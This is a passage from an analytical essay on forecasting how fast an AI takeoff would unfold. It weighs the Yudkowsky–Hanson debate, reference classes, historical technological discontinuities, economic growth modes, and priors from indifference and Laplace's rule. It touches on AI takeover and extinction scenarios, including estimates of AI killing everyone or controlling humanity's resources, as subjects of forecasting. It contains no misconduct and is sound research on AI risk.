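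Yudkowsky's example was Moore's Law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. Human engineers produce that growth, so its pace probably depends partly on how fast they think. If minds running a million times faster replaced them, he would expect progress to speed up, regardless of the past trend. Economists know a similar point about policy as the Lucas critique. Hanson also allowed for a break from past trends, giving a probability of between a quarter and a half that his own series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before.

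Yudkowsky's most extreme case was the origin of life. As far as anyone knows, nothing in the universe had copied itself for billions of years, so nobody could have foreseen squirrels by extending earlier trends. The atoms in the first self-copying molecule still behaved as atoms always had, so someone could in principle have worked out what would happen. But Yudkowsky didn't claim that he would have managed it, so the example is a better argument against extending trends than for causal reasoning.

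Hanson took him to mean that nothing was similar enough to the coming event for analogy to be useful, which left only causal models. He replied in a post called "Abstraction, Not Analogy", where an *abstraction* keeps some details of a thing and ignores the rest. You need details such as a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its colour and texture to judge how it would look on a wall. A hammer and a mask of similar colour and texture are therefore alike for a decorator, but not for someone packing a tool kit. Hanson concluded that an abstraction should be judged by whether it suits the purpose, because no similarity is deep or superficial in itself.

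For a machine that suddenly speeds up growth, Hanson preferred the abstractions of growth economics. Thousands of researchers had tested these on many different cases over decades, while few people besides Yudkowsky had used the ones he devised. In Hanson's terms, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar to the arrival of machine minds.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, answered that abstractions are never neutral, because people use them to decide which things to group together when making predictions. He argued that using one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI already makes most of the case that AI will behave like the others. He asked what justified putting them all in one category.

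He illustrated this with Socrates, whom an Athenian court condemned to drink hemlock. One observer predicts that Socrates will die because he is human and the other humans who drank hemlock died. A second has never seen anyone drink it, but makes the same prediction from knowing that the coniine in hemlock disrupts the junction between nerves and muscles, and that Socrates's body has the relevant chemistry. Both are correct. If the next person to drink it came from another planet, the first observer would have to decide whether the visitor was similar enough to an Athenian, and couldn't determine that from records of Athenian deaths. The second could ask whether the visitor had nerves and muscles that worked in the same way.

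One reader objected that the example unfairly matched a child's reasoning against a graduate's, and that the real problem was how much anyone knows about the underlying mechanics. This is a good objection. The second observer can be confident because chemists have studied a great many molecules, and nobody has an equally well-tested theory of how an AI improves itself. Yudkowsky had raised a related point in *The Outside View's Domain*, an imaginary dialogue in which Plato observes that engineers planning a moon landing still rely on each screw behaving as it always has.

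Hanson replied that his list of past events wasn't arbitrary. Yudkowsky was describing a system whose power depends mainly on its knowledge and whose growth suddenly increases because of a stronger feedback loop. Growth economists had spent decades studying systems that were similar in those ways.

Yudkowsky's criticism of the grouping seems right, partly for a reason he didn't give. A list of times when growth suddenly sped up includes only successes, so it can't show how often a promising new factor fails to speed anything up. Hanson partly fills this gap in a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*. He wrote that many dozens of factors had come and gone or changed in importance over the last few million years, but overall growth had suddenly and lastingly sped up only three times. He concluded that one more factor, such as an AI's ability to redesign itself, was unlikely to cause a fourth unless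 there was some reason to think it unusually powerful.

In the same post, Hanson claimed only that such events provide a "useful if weak" prior about how rare they are, what tends to cause them and how widely the gains spread. He denied that any hidden law requires them to have the same causes or arrive on a schedule. If "many dozens" means 60 factors, three successes give each factor a prior of 5%. Evidence that is 20 times more likely if the factor speeds up growth than if it doesn't would raise that to about 51%. So someone who accepts Hanson's prior still has to examine how AI would improve itself.

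Hanson can estimate T, but only from a handful of very different events. Yudkowsky has a plausible cause, but he said it would let him conclude only that things should speed up, not by how much, so we can't use it to tell whether T is five weeks or five years.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky accused Hanson, among others, of playing reference class tennis. He complained that Hanson always returned to farming and industry, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil returned to technologies that improve as steadily as computer chips. Someone else argued from evolution that nature would stay as brutal as ever after AI arrived.

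In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky put self-improving AI in a class with the origin of life and the origin of human design, and drew the lesson that people who expect things to go on much as before will look "pathetically overconservative". But he didn't think this proved anything. After a sudden takeoff, people could say that the takeoff had resembled the origin of life and not the invention of farming, and after a gradual one they could say the reverse.

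Yudkowsky does trust past cases for predicting when people will finish their Christmas shopping, an example that comes from an experiment. People who planned their shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas. In another experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they said they usually finished. Asking about past essays works here because the next essay is similar to many the students have already written.

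Yudkowsky's rule is that the new case should differ from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. Read literally, the rule would always let a forecaster pass by choosing more varied past cases. Animal brains, farming and steam power, for example, are so different that AI may differ from them no more than they do from each other. But Yudkowsky also wanted many past cases with similar forces at work in each, and three or four transitions spread over hundreds of millions of years don't meet that standard.

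Hanson objected that he had never treated his projection as the last word, and Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson usually didn't try to end the discussion. Hanson also said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Another forecaster later made a similar point about Yudkowsky's barrel, arguing that even treating next Christmas as one more draw from it is a judgement, though a far easier one than any about AI.

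Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, has argued for dropping the term "outside view". He had heard people use it for reference classes, extended trends, averages of several methods, deference to experts, and the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. The outside view gained its good reputation from experiments on reference classes, and he thought people were using that reputation to justify the rest. He had heard people call the same well-known forecast of AI timelines an outside view and an inside view, so he listed it under both. If forecasters had to say "reference class", others would naturally ask which class and why.

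Someone also told Kokotajlo that people can understand an AGI takeoff only through the outside view, because nobody has ever seen one. He thought this was exactly backwards, since the outside view would need a record of past takeoffs to be effective. Yudkowsky doubted that banning the term "outside view" would help, because people would describe whatever they were doing as reference class forecasting instead. Yudkowsky may be right, but that label would at least be easier to challenge.

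### How much the choice of class matters

Freitas-Groff shows how far apart the answers can be. Different ways of choosing and combining reference classes gave priors for AI causing human extinction by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a difference of more than 1,600 times. The classes themselves vary about as much:

| Reference class | Outcome | Lowest and highest estimates | Weighted average |
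|---|---|---|---|
| Species living alongside a newly arrived, more capable one | Extinction | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Killing everyone | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

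None of these classes is obviously right. Arguments about dangerous AI are mostly about intelligence, so they should apply to intelligent animals too. But people drove other species extinct in ways that AI might not repeat. Defects in cars and medicines are well documented, but a faulty car is probably a poor guide to an AI with the wrong goals.

The figure for inventions is especially sensitive to how many past inventions the forecaster counts as threatening. No invention has wiped out humanity, so Freitas-Groff uses a formula that gives some probability to things that have never happened. Under this formula, the chance that the next threatening invention causes extinction falls as the count rises, from about 6% with seven past inventions to 0.6% with 81.

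Freitas-Groff doesn't think reference class tennis is a fatal objection, because some classes are more credible than others and comparing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, someone who gives a lot of weight to what humans did to other animals should be more worried about AI. The choice of class also matters less for some outcomes. Estimates of the share of humanity's current resources that AI would end up controlling ranged from 5% to 60%, only a twelvefold difference.

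In *Against most AI risk analogies*, Barnett complains that people often test other people's comparisons more carefully than their own. Cotra had rejected a comparison between AI and Google Maps because people designed Google Maps and wrote its code, and developers don't make modern AI that way. Barnett agreed, but asked whether the comparison with a baby chimpanzee was much better. Under the third step of the test, someone who uses the chimpanzee comparison has to add an explanation it lacks of why training would give an AI anything equivalent to the strength and inherited instincts that make an adult chimpanzee dangerous.

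A comparison can hold despite many differences if they don't affect its point. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding between different things, which don't need to look alike. The comparison Barnett's opponents make between AIs and animals therefore doesn't fail just because the two look different.

### The industrial revolution as a guide to T

Someone who expects T to be long might cite the industrial revolution, because Britain took generations to industrialise. Like takeoff, the industrial revolution involved a loop in which machines helped to produce more machines. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, and the coal fuelled more steam engines. Similarly, an AI that does research helps to produce a better AI.

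The main difference is that people had to design better steam engines, while AI could design its own successors. People also had to learn new trades and teach them to others, while a company can copy a trained AI. It is less clear how much past progress depended on inventors learning from one another. Hanson thinks the great accelerations happened mainly because people found better ways to share innovations. If so, an AI company that kept its discoveries secret might progress more slowly than one that shared them, though millions of AI copies working for one company might do most of the necessary sharing among themselves.

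Industrialisation was slow for several reasons, not all of which apply to T. Inventors worked at human speed, and workers took years to train. With AI doing the research, those delays should mostly disappear. Factory owners also had to raise money, put up buildings and wait for materials. AI companies may still have to build chip factories and power stations, and an experiment that needs a month of computing still takes a month. The industrial revolution is therefore a good reason to look for physical delays in T, but it gives little reason to expect T to last for generations.

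Hanson (2006), in *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions*, uses the same history to predict a much shorter transition. Each earlier transition took less time than the economy had previously needed to double, so the next one should take less than fifteen years. This prediction does not assume that AI will develop at the pace of steam power. But it relies on a pattern in a few cases, without an established cause, so it does not pass the third step. It also concerns the economy, which might be transformed before AI is far beyond human ability, or long afterwards. Fifteen years is therefore not a firm upper limit for T.

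### The evolution of humans as a guide to T

People who expect a sudden takeoff in AI often compare it to human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, and a human brain has only about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's (86 billion against 28 billion), but only humans have built cities and travelled to the moon. If a fairly small change in the brain made such a large difference in ability, a fairly small improvement in AI might too.

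Evolution and AI development both try many designs and keep those that do well by some standard. But evolution favours animals that leave more offspring, whether or not they are clever, while AI developers deliberately look for more capable systems. Brain size alone can't explain what happened, since an African elephant has about 250 billion neurons, more than a human has. The third step is therefore the difficult one, and there are at least three possible explanations.

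Yudkowsky argues that evolution had always favoured better brains, because they helped animals survive and reproduce, and that further improvements eventually began to bring much larger benefits. If the same is true of AI, small improvements could produce a jump in capability.

Christiano doubts that evolution was selecting strongly for intelligence until quite recently. Once it was, progress may have been gradual, and it looks sudden only compared with the long period before. Developers have wanted useful AI from the beginning, so on this account the analogy wouldn't hold and they shouldn't expect a similar surprise. However, developers' aims could change too. If a company that had trained its AI mainly to talk to customers started training it mainly to do AI research, the AI's research ability might improve abruptly.

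A third explanation is culture. Once people became good enough at learning from one another, each generation could start from earlier discoveries, and knowledge built up quickly. The implications for AI are unclear. Language models already learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may have taken this step before T begins. But if thousands of copies could each learn something different and then combine what they learned, that might be another such step.

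Nobody has shown which explanation is right, so human evolution is weak evidence for a sudden jump in ability. It is even weaker evidence about the length of T. The change from apelike ancestors to modern humans took millions of years, and no one in this debate expects T to be that long. A forecaster who wanted to get a T of a few months from this comparison would also have to estimate how much faster AI research is than evolution, and that number can't be found in human history.

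### Whether "no analogy" is a matter of degree

The Reynolds analogy in engineering works only in some conditions. When hot gas flows through a cooler tube, it loses momentum through friction and loses heat to the walls. The analogy, named after the nineteenth-century engineer Osborne Reynolds, is that these two losses happen in the same way. This is useful because friction is easy to work out from the drop in pressure, while heat loss is much harder to measure. As Norton describes, experiments showed that the analogy is a rough approximation for gases in turbulent flow, but fails for liquids and for any fluid flowing smoothly. Engineers ask how large the error will be in a particular pipe, rather than whether heat and momentum are analogous in general.

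Forecasters can treat AI in the same way, although they have far fewer measurements. The industrial revolution deserves some weight in estimates of physical delays but very little in estimates of research speed. Human evolution deserves a little weight in judging whether ability could jump, and almost none in estimating how many months T will last. These weights could change if, for instance, someone found out why human abilities grew so quickly.

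Some comparisons deserve no weight, like the one between the swans and the lines. We can dismiss that one because we understand both subjects well enough to see that nothing connects them. Someone who thinks that no past case tells us anything about T would have to show the same for each case and each cause of delay. Adopting the no-analogy default means assuming this without checking.

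## Counting how often earlier technologies brought sudden jumps

Even if no single past case is a good guide to an unprecedented technology, a forecaster can start from how often technologies in general have improved suddenly. This record applies to AI because AI is also a technology. Similarly, a builder fitting his first houseboat kitchen can estimate the chance of delay from how often building jobs run late.

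AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, tried to find that starting point. The researchers collected suggestions of inventions that might have brought sudden progress. For each, they chose something measurable, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and looked up how it had changed over time. They called a jump in such a trend a *discontinuity* and measured its size by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled.

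Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. This 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so it is a discontinuity of 95 years.

The investigation covered 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty trends had a jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. Some of these jumps may only reflect gaps in the data, so Katja Grace, one of the main authors, judged which were clearly off the earlier trend. Twelve trends (32%) had a clear jump of more than a hundred years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) traces all of these jumps to ten events, including an Egyptian pyramid, two telegraph cables and the George Washington Bridge.

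| Development | What the researchers measured | Size of the largest jump |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which any material superconducts | 140 years |
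| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Playing strength | None over 10 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in labelling images | None over 10 years |

Explosives went from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength over roughly a thousand years. The early atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT by weight, counting the whole bomb. Chess programs, by contrast, improved so steadily that a jump to four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stood out to Grace.

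AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress at recognising images, and chess, a famous goal of AI research, provide limited evidence that AI improves smoothly. They represent only two trends, and the one for AlexNet rests on two years of earlier contest results.

### Why 32% is an upper bound

AI Impacts looked for jumps in trends where people had told it there might be some, rather than picking trends at random. It therefore treats its figures as a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are in similar trends. There is also a smaller bias in the other direction, because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and could have missed jumps at other times.

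Jumps can also look common or very rare depending on how the same data are summarized. About a third of the trends had a large, clear jump at some point, and such jumps made up 14% of all the progress in an average trend. But the average trend had only one per thousand years, and only 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. This may be why Grace wrote that large jumps were more common than expected, while AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) refers to an "extremely low base rate for all technologies". For T, the rate per year seems more relevant, since the question is whether a jump will come at one particular time.

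### How the choice of measure changes the answer

The first transatlantic telegraph could send a 140-character message far faster than a ship could. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Similarly, the atomic bomb was clearly ahead of earlier explosives in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead in energy per dollar.

How far ahead of its time a technology appears also depends on the trend assumed and on what is measured. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Compared with a trend of steady percentage growth, it was about 400 years early. But naval ships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and compared with that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. In *Discontinuous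 progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere measured length instead and got 41 years, because nobody built a longer ship until 1899.

In the AI Impacts data, the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size or a building's height, had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. One likely reason is that engineers can greatly improve one feature if they are willing to sacrifice others. Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 could send a shell 25 miles up, when the previous record that AI Impacts knew of was about one mile, but its shells were small, its barrel wore out quickly, and it was too inaccurate to hit any target smaller than a city.

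T ends when AI is far more capable than any person. That is more like overall performance than a single feature, which is some reason to expect fewer jumps. However, skill at AI research is narrower, and a jump in that alone could shorten T.

A gradual trend can also produce a jump when it crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane was about as fast as an ocean liner, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further each year, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace thinks people following rocket development could have predicted a similar jump in the 1950s, since any missile that follows a ballistic path across an ocean has to be extremely fast.

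AI research could have such a threshold. As long as AI needs a person for one step of each project, that person limits the pace, however fast AI does the rest. If AI then learns to do that step too, all the speed it had gained on the other steps would take effect at once, at about the moment T begins.

### A less selective sample

In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a list on Wikipedia, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. They include nuclear power, condoms and roller coasters. After reading briefly about each, mostly on Wikipedia, Sempere judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. Twelve of the 50 had jumps that seemed big, a base rate of 24%. Sempere guessed that a third of these 12, or 8% of the 50, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard for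 a large, clear jump.

A reader who had worked on the AI Impacts investigation checked this guess against the technologies that both studies covered. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly having big jumps, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three of those, all large and clear. That is 3 in 7 rather than 1 in 3, but the difference means little with so few cases. The reader also suspected that broad fields such as robotics had more chances to include a jump. Sempere then split the list into broad and narrow technologies and found big jumps in 24% of each.

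Sempere later brought up this sample in reply to *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a 2021 discussion among Christiano, Yudkowsky and others, because participants kept mentioning 5% and the base rate was much higher. One participant accepted 24% as a reasonable probability of a big jump somewhere in a field's history, but the discussion was about a jump at one particular point, when AI first reaches roughly human level. The participant also expected fewer surprises in a field where many people had been working hard for sixty years.

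The timing of jumps makes a large difference. Excluding printing, the technologies with big jumps took an average of 88 years to have one, counting from 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. Sempere turned this into a chance of roughly 1% a year for technologies that have a jump at all. If about 10% of technologies ever have a large, clear jump, the chance for a given technology is about 0.1% a year, or 1% a decade. For AI, Sempere raised the 10% to 30% and the 1% a year to 2%, which gives a chance of between 5% and 6% a decade. That is close to the figure Sempere had thought was too low, though it applies to a stricter kind of jump.

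These numbers are rough. Sempere raised the figures for AI by intuition, partly because the language model GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. One reader answered that GPT-3 had followed a known relationship between a model's size and how well it predicts text. Another pointed out that GPT-3 could have been on trend at predicting text and still been a jump in reasoning or writing code. Readers also disputed some of the 50 judgements. For example, Sempere thought the invention of the type of transistor used in modern chips had probably brought a big jump, but the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept growing at almost the same rate.

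Sempere also raised a more basic problem: these probabilities might apply only while humans do the research. T begins when human researchers are no longer needed, so the sample is better evidence about whether AI will jump on the way to human level than about what happens afterwards.

### Fast change without a jump

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate, so even a very large jump may not count if the trend was already steep. Another reader of Sempere's post gave the example of a secret government AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which might have cost $1 trillion in 2020, when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. If such a programme had finished the next day, the size of the largest project would have grown ten-thousand-fold overnight. But computing for AI was growing so quickly that this would have been a discontinuity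 of slightly under four years, too small for AI Impacts to count.

A lasting change in the rate of progress probably matters more for T than a single jump, but Grace noticed that the two often occur together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor of 1987, for instance, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4. Grace made this comparison quickly and thought someone should check it before relying on it.

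### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) looks for changes of this kind in the growth of the whole economy. He divides the past into long periods of steady growth, separated by rare transitions to a much faster rate.

| What was growing | Beginning around | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| The largest animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years |
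| The population of human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years |
| The farming economy | 4700 BC | 900 years |
| The industrial economy | 1730 | 15 years |

The older figures depend on very little data. The human population went from roughly 10,000 to 4 million over about two million years of hunting and gathering. That is between eight and nine doublings, or one about every 230,000 years if growth was steady. But hardly any population estimates exist in between, so we don't know how steady growth was.

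In June 2008 Hanson used these periods to forecast the next one. *Outside View of Singularity* predicts a transition that takes "a few years at most", after which the economy doubles every week to a month. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum the same month, explains the reasoning. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming, so the next economy might grow 60 to 250 times as fast as today's.

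Dividing 15 years by those two factors actually gives about three months and three weeks, respectively. The 1998 paper gave even shorter doubling times, of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, because in its preferred model the industrial economy had not finished speeding up and would eventually double every 6.3 years. The exact figures therefore depend on how one interprets the last century of growth.

To estimate how long a transition lasts, Hanson modeled total output as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x and y are the outputs of the old and new economies. When a is 1, the two outputs add up. A large a gives a sudden switch to whichever is bigger, and an a close to zero gives a very gradual one. The best-fitting a was 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and workers, and 0.094 for the change to industry, which helped farming as well as replacing it. Even with a transition as gradual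 as the industrial one, Hanson found that the economy would grow by a larger factor within six years of the first noticeable change than it had in the previous two million years.

The paper tests the model using only data up to 1900. A simpler version predicted that the world economy would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The version Hanson preferred predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the shift to industry forty years too late. This is a fairly good result, but industrialisation was well under way by 1900, so the test doesn't show that anyone could use the model to foresee a *new* period of growth.

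A harder test is to forecast the industrial revolution using only the change from hunting to farming, which made growth 250 times faster. Someone who expected another jump of that size would have been right that a great acceleration was possible, but would have expected the economy to double about every three and a half years instead of every 15. If they had also expected the farming economy to double as many times as the hunting economy had, they would have put the industrial revolution more than a thousand years too late.

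In a LessWrong comment on a model similar to Hanson's, Brian Holtz doubted that two transitions in human history were enough to suggest any law. Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume the present growth rate will last forever either, so any forecast needs a model. Both points seem right, so there is reason to distrust the figure of a week to a month, but not to assume growth of 3% a year forever instead.

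Hanson uses history to argue that change will be much faster than most people expect, so the no-analogy default would exclude his forecast too. But the forecast is not an estimate of T, because it requires only machines that can do most mental work about as well as people.

### Bostrom's base rate of zero

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew almost the opposite lesson from history in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the book, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. He wrote that a change as large and quick as a fast or moderate takeoff has a base rate of zero and "lacks precedent outside myth and religion".

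Bostrom and Hanson can both be right about the past, because they measure speed differently. The shift to farming took a few thousand years, very short compared with the 230,000 years the hunting population took to double. The shift to industry took a few centuries, while the farming economy took 900 years to double. In calendar time, though, both shifts took far longer than a few years. Hanson assumes that the next transition will be short compared with the present doubling time, as the earlier ones were compared with theirs. If transitions instead take a certain number of years regardless of how fast the economy is growing, the record is a reason to expect a slow one.

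Despite the count of zero, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, because he expected the effort going into AI to rise steeply and further improvements not to get much harder. Someone in the reading group replied that he had passed over potentially substantial evidence. They proposed counting how often people had seen equally good reasons to expect an explosive change, and how often one had followed. The lack of past explosions may be irrelevant if nobody has had such good reasons before, but if people have often had them and nothing happened, we should hesitate to expect an explosion this time.

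To judge how likely an AI explosion is, it is better to ask how often explosions followed when people had similar grounds for expecting them than to ask how often explosions have happened. One such case is Engelbart's laboratory, which used its own tools to build better tools, and no explosion followed. *Superintelligence 6* adds a small test of Bostrom's premise that more money and attention bring faster progress. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but several measures of progress continued in almost straight lines. To avoid another round of reference class tennis, a proper answer would need dozens of such cases, collected by someone who didn't already know how each turned out.

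Until someone makes that list, the count of zero fast transitions is weak evidence, because it comes from only about three great transitions, if we count the arrival of humans. Even if a third of such transitions took only a few years, there would be about a 30% chance of seeing three slow ones in a row, so the record hardly distinguishes "never" from "one time in three". These transitions show that growth of a few per cent a year is not a permanent limit, but we can't infer from them whether the next one would take two years or fifty.

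The larger samples are a firmer basis for estimating the chance of a large jump in AI in the decade around the start of T, and a prior between 1% and 10% seems reasonable. A forecaster who put the chance at one in a million would be ignoring the telegraph and the atomic bomb, and one who put it at 90% would need strong evidence specific to AI. This prior covers only the chance that progress leaves its trend. A forecaster who expects no jump still has to estimate how steep the trend will be once AI does the research.

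## What can be said about speed from ignorance alone

Even counting earlier jumps requires assuming that AI has something in common with telegraphs and ships. Suppose a forecaster rejects that too and thinks nothing from the past carries over to T. If the symmetry reply is right, this forecaster has no reason left to expect a fast takeoff rather than a slow one. But they might still be able to work out a probability from ignorance alone, just as people who know nothing about a coin give heads a probability of one half.

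### Knight and Keynes on what nobody can calculate

The economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) describes three ways of reaching a probability. People can calculate the chance of throwing a six with a perfect die, and throwing it thousands of times would add nothing. Nobody can calculate the chance that a building will burn down, but an insurer can look up how many similar buildings burned. Knight thought a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because his situation is "so entirely unique" that there are too few others like it to tabulate. The manufacturer instead goes through the figures and forms an estimate.

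A champagne maker can treat burst bottles as an ordinary cost because he knows that a fairly constant share will burst, but a manufacturer can't do the same with the chance that his bigger factory will fail.

T is like Knight's factory, but the comparison supports the no-analogy default less than it may seem to. Knight also wrote that nothing in experience is absolutely unique, that people can always find similar cases if they accept loose enough similarities, and that all reasoning about the future rests on analogy. His manufacturer has no table of frequencies, but he still forms an estimate and judges how far to trust it, based partly on how well his earlier judgements turned out.

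Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, thought science gives no basis for calculating any probability on questions such as how soon a new invention will become obsolete or what copper will cost in twenty years. "We simply do not know," he wrote. He considered the weather only moderately uncertain, and roulette not uncertain at all.

People still have to act. Keynes wrote that they treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience justifies, assume that current opinion already accounts for the future, and copy everyone else. He warned that views formed this way can change suddenly because so little supports them.

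Some arguments about T fit this description. Someone who rules out history as a guide may still expect a fast takeoff because AI improved quickly last year, or because most of their colleagues expect one. That person is relying on the habits Keynes described, not on ignorance alone.

### The principle of indifference

Keynes also named the *principle of indifference*, which is supposed to turn ignorance into numbers: if you know of no reason to expect one alternative over another, you should give them equal probabilities. This works for a coin, but Knight thought coins were a special case. We know there is no reason to expect heads over tails, because the coin is symmetrical and someone has tossed it properly, but nobody knows anything like that about T.

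Norton's *Problems for Probability* repeats Keynes's example of a book whose cover you haven't seen. You have no more reason to think it is red than that it isn't, so the probability of red is one half. By the same reasoning, so are the probabilities of black and of blue. These add up to one and a half, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than one. The same problem arises if you ask separately whether T will be under a month, between a month and a year, or over a year.

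An obvious repair is to apply the rule only to the most specific outcomes. For example, two tossed coins can show no heads, one head or two heads, but these are not equally likely, because one head can come about in two ways. Norton replies that we know this only because we know how people toss coins. If the two coins are in a collector's display, the collector may well have placed one heads up and the other tails up. Time also has no smallest unit, so a forecaster can't list the most specific values of T and has to decide which intervals to treat as equally likely.

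Suppose everyone knows that a takeoff will last between one day and 100 years. One person spreads the probability evenly over the duration, so that each year gets about 1%. Another is unsure even of the order of magnitude, and gives the range from one to ten days the same probability as the range from ten to 100 days. A third spreads the probability evenly over the speed, which is 1/T per day for a takeoff that lasts T days.

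| What the forecaster treats as equally likely | Chance that T is under a year | Chance that T is over ten years | Middle estimate of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lengths of time | 1% | 90% | 50 years |
| All orders of magnitude | 56% | 22% | About six months |
| All speeds (1/T) | 99.7% | 0.02% | Two days |

These people all followed the rule correctly, but they disagree because equal steps in speed do not correspond to equal steps in time. The upper half of the range of speeds covers only takeoffs lasting one to two days, while the lower half covers everything from two days to a century.

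Philosophers have long known about this problem. Keynes gave the example of a substance's density and its volume per unit of mass, which are reciprocals. If the density is between 1 and 3, indifference about density makes it equally likely to be above or below 2, but indifference about volume makes the density equally likely to be above or below 1.5. Keynes proposed restrictions on the principle of indifference to avoid such contradictions, but the mathematician Frank Ramsey (1922) noticed that they don't rule out this example.

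The even spread over orders of magnitude has the best claim to be neutral, because it gives the same answer whether it is applied to the time T or the speed 1/T. But it depends on the limits set for T. If the shortest possible takeoff is an hour instead of a day, the chance that T is under a year rises from 56% to 66%. If the longest is 1,000 years instead of 100, the chance falls from 56% to 46%. Someone who knows nothing about T doesn't know these limits either, and without them the probability can't be spread evenly, because there are infinitely many orders of magnitude.

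Other attempts to find the one correct answer have also had problems. In the best-known test case, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely it is that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The answer is one quarter, one third or one half, depending on how the line is picked. Bertrand thought the question was badly posed. Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that there are only two ways to rescue the principle, which are to show that Bertrand treated several different questions as one or that his question has a single answer, and criticises the leading attempt at each. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen considers it settled that neither this principle nor any other kind of logic can fix a unique probability.

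Norton instead keeps the idea that someone with no reason to prefer one outcome to another shouldn't prefer it, and gives up the assumption that probabilities can express this. If the evidence has no bearing on T, then "under a week", "between a week and a year", "under a year" and "over a year" all have the same support. These equal degrees of support can't be probabilities, because the probability of "under a year" would have to be the sum of the first two.

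Ignorance alone seems to be no reason to expect a fast takeoff rather than a slow one, or to give the two even odds. Someone who gives "fast" and "slow" 50% each has chosen to use two categories and where to draw the line between them. Someone who concludes from ignorance that takeoff will probably be over in days, or that we probably have decades, is relying on a choice of scale they haven't defended.

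### Laplace's rule and the arrival of AGI

Forecasters have had more success with a method that uses only one fact, how long people have been trying to develop the technology. It comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

Laplace assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under these assumptions, his *rule of succession* says that after N failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + 2). This is the share of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

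AI research began in 1956, so by 2021 there had been 65 years without AGI. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gave a 1 in 67 chance of AGI in the next year, a 1 in 68 chance in the year after if AGI had still not arrived, and so on. The chance of 15 more years without AGI was 66/67 × 67/68 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 66/81, or 81.5%. That made the chance of AGI within those 15 years about 18.5%.

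Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, got 20% by counting from a year earlier, but explained why the result is unreliable. In 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, yet very few ambitious projects succeed that quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length, rising from 83% with two-year trials to 99% with monthly ones.

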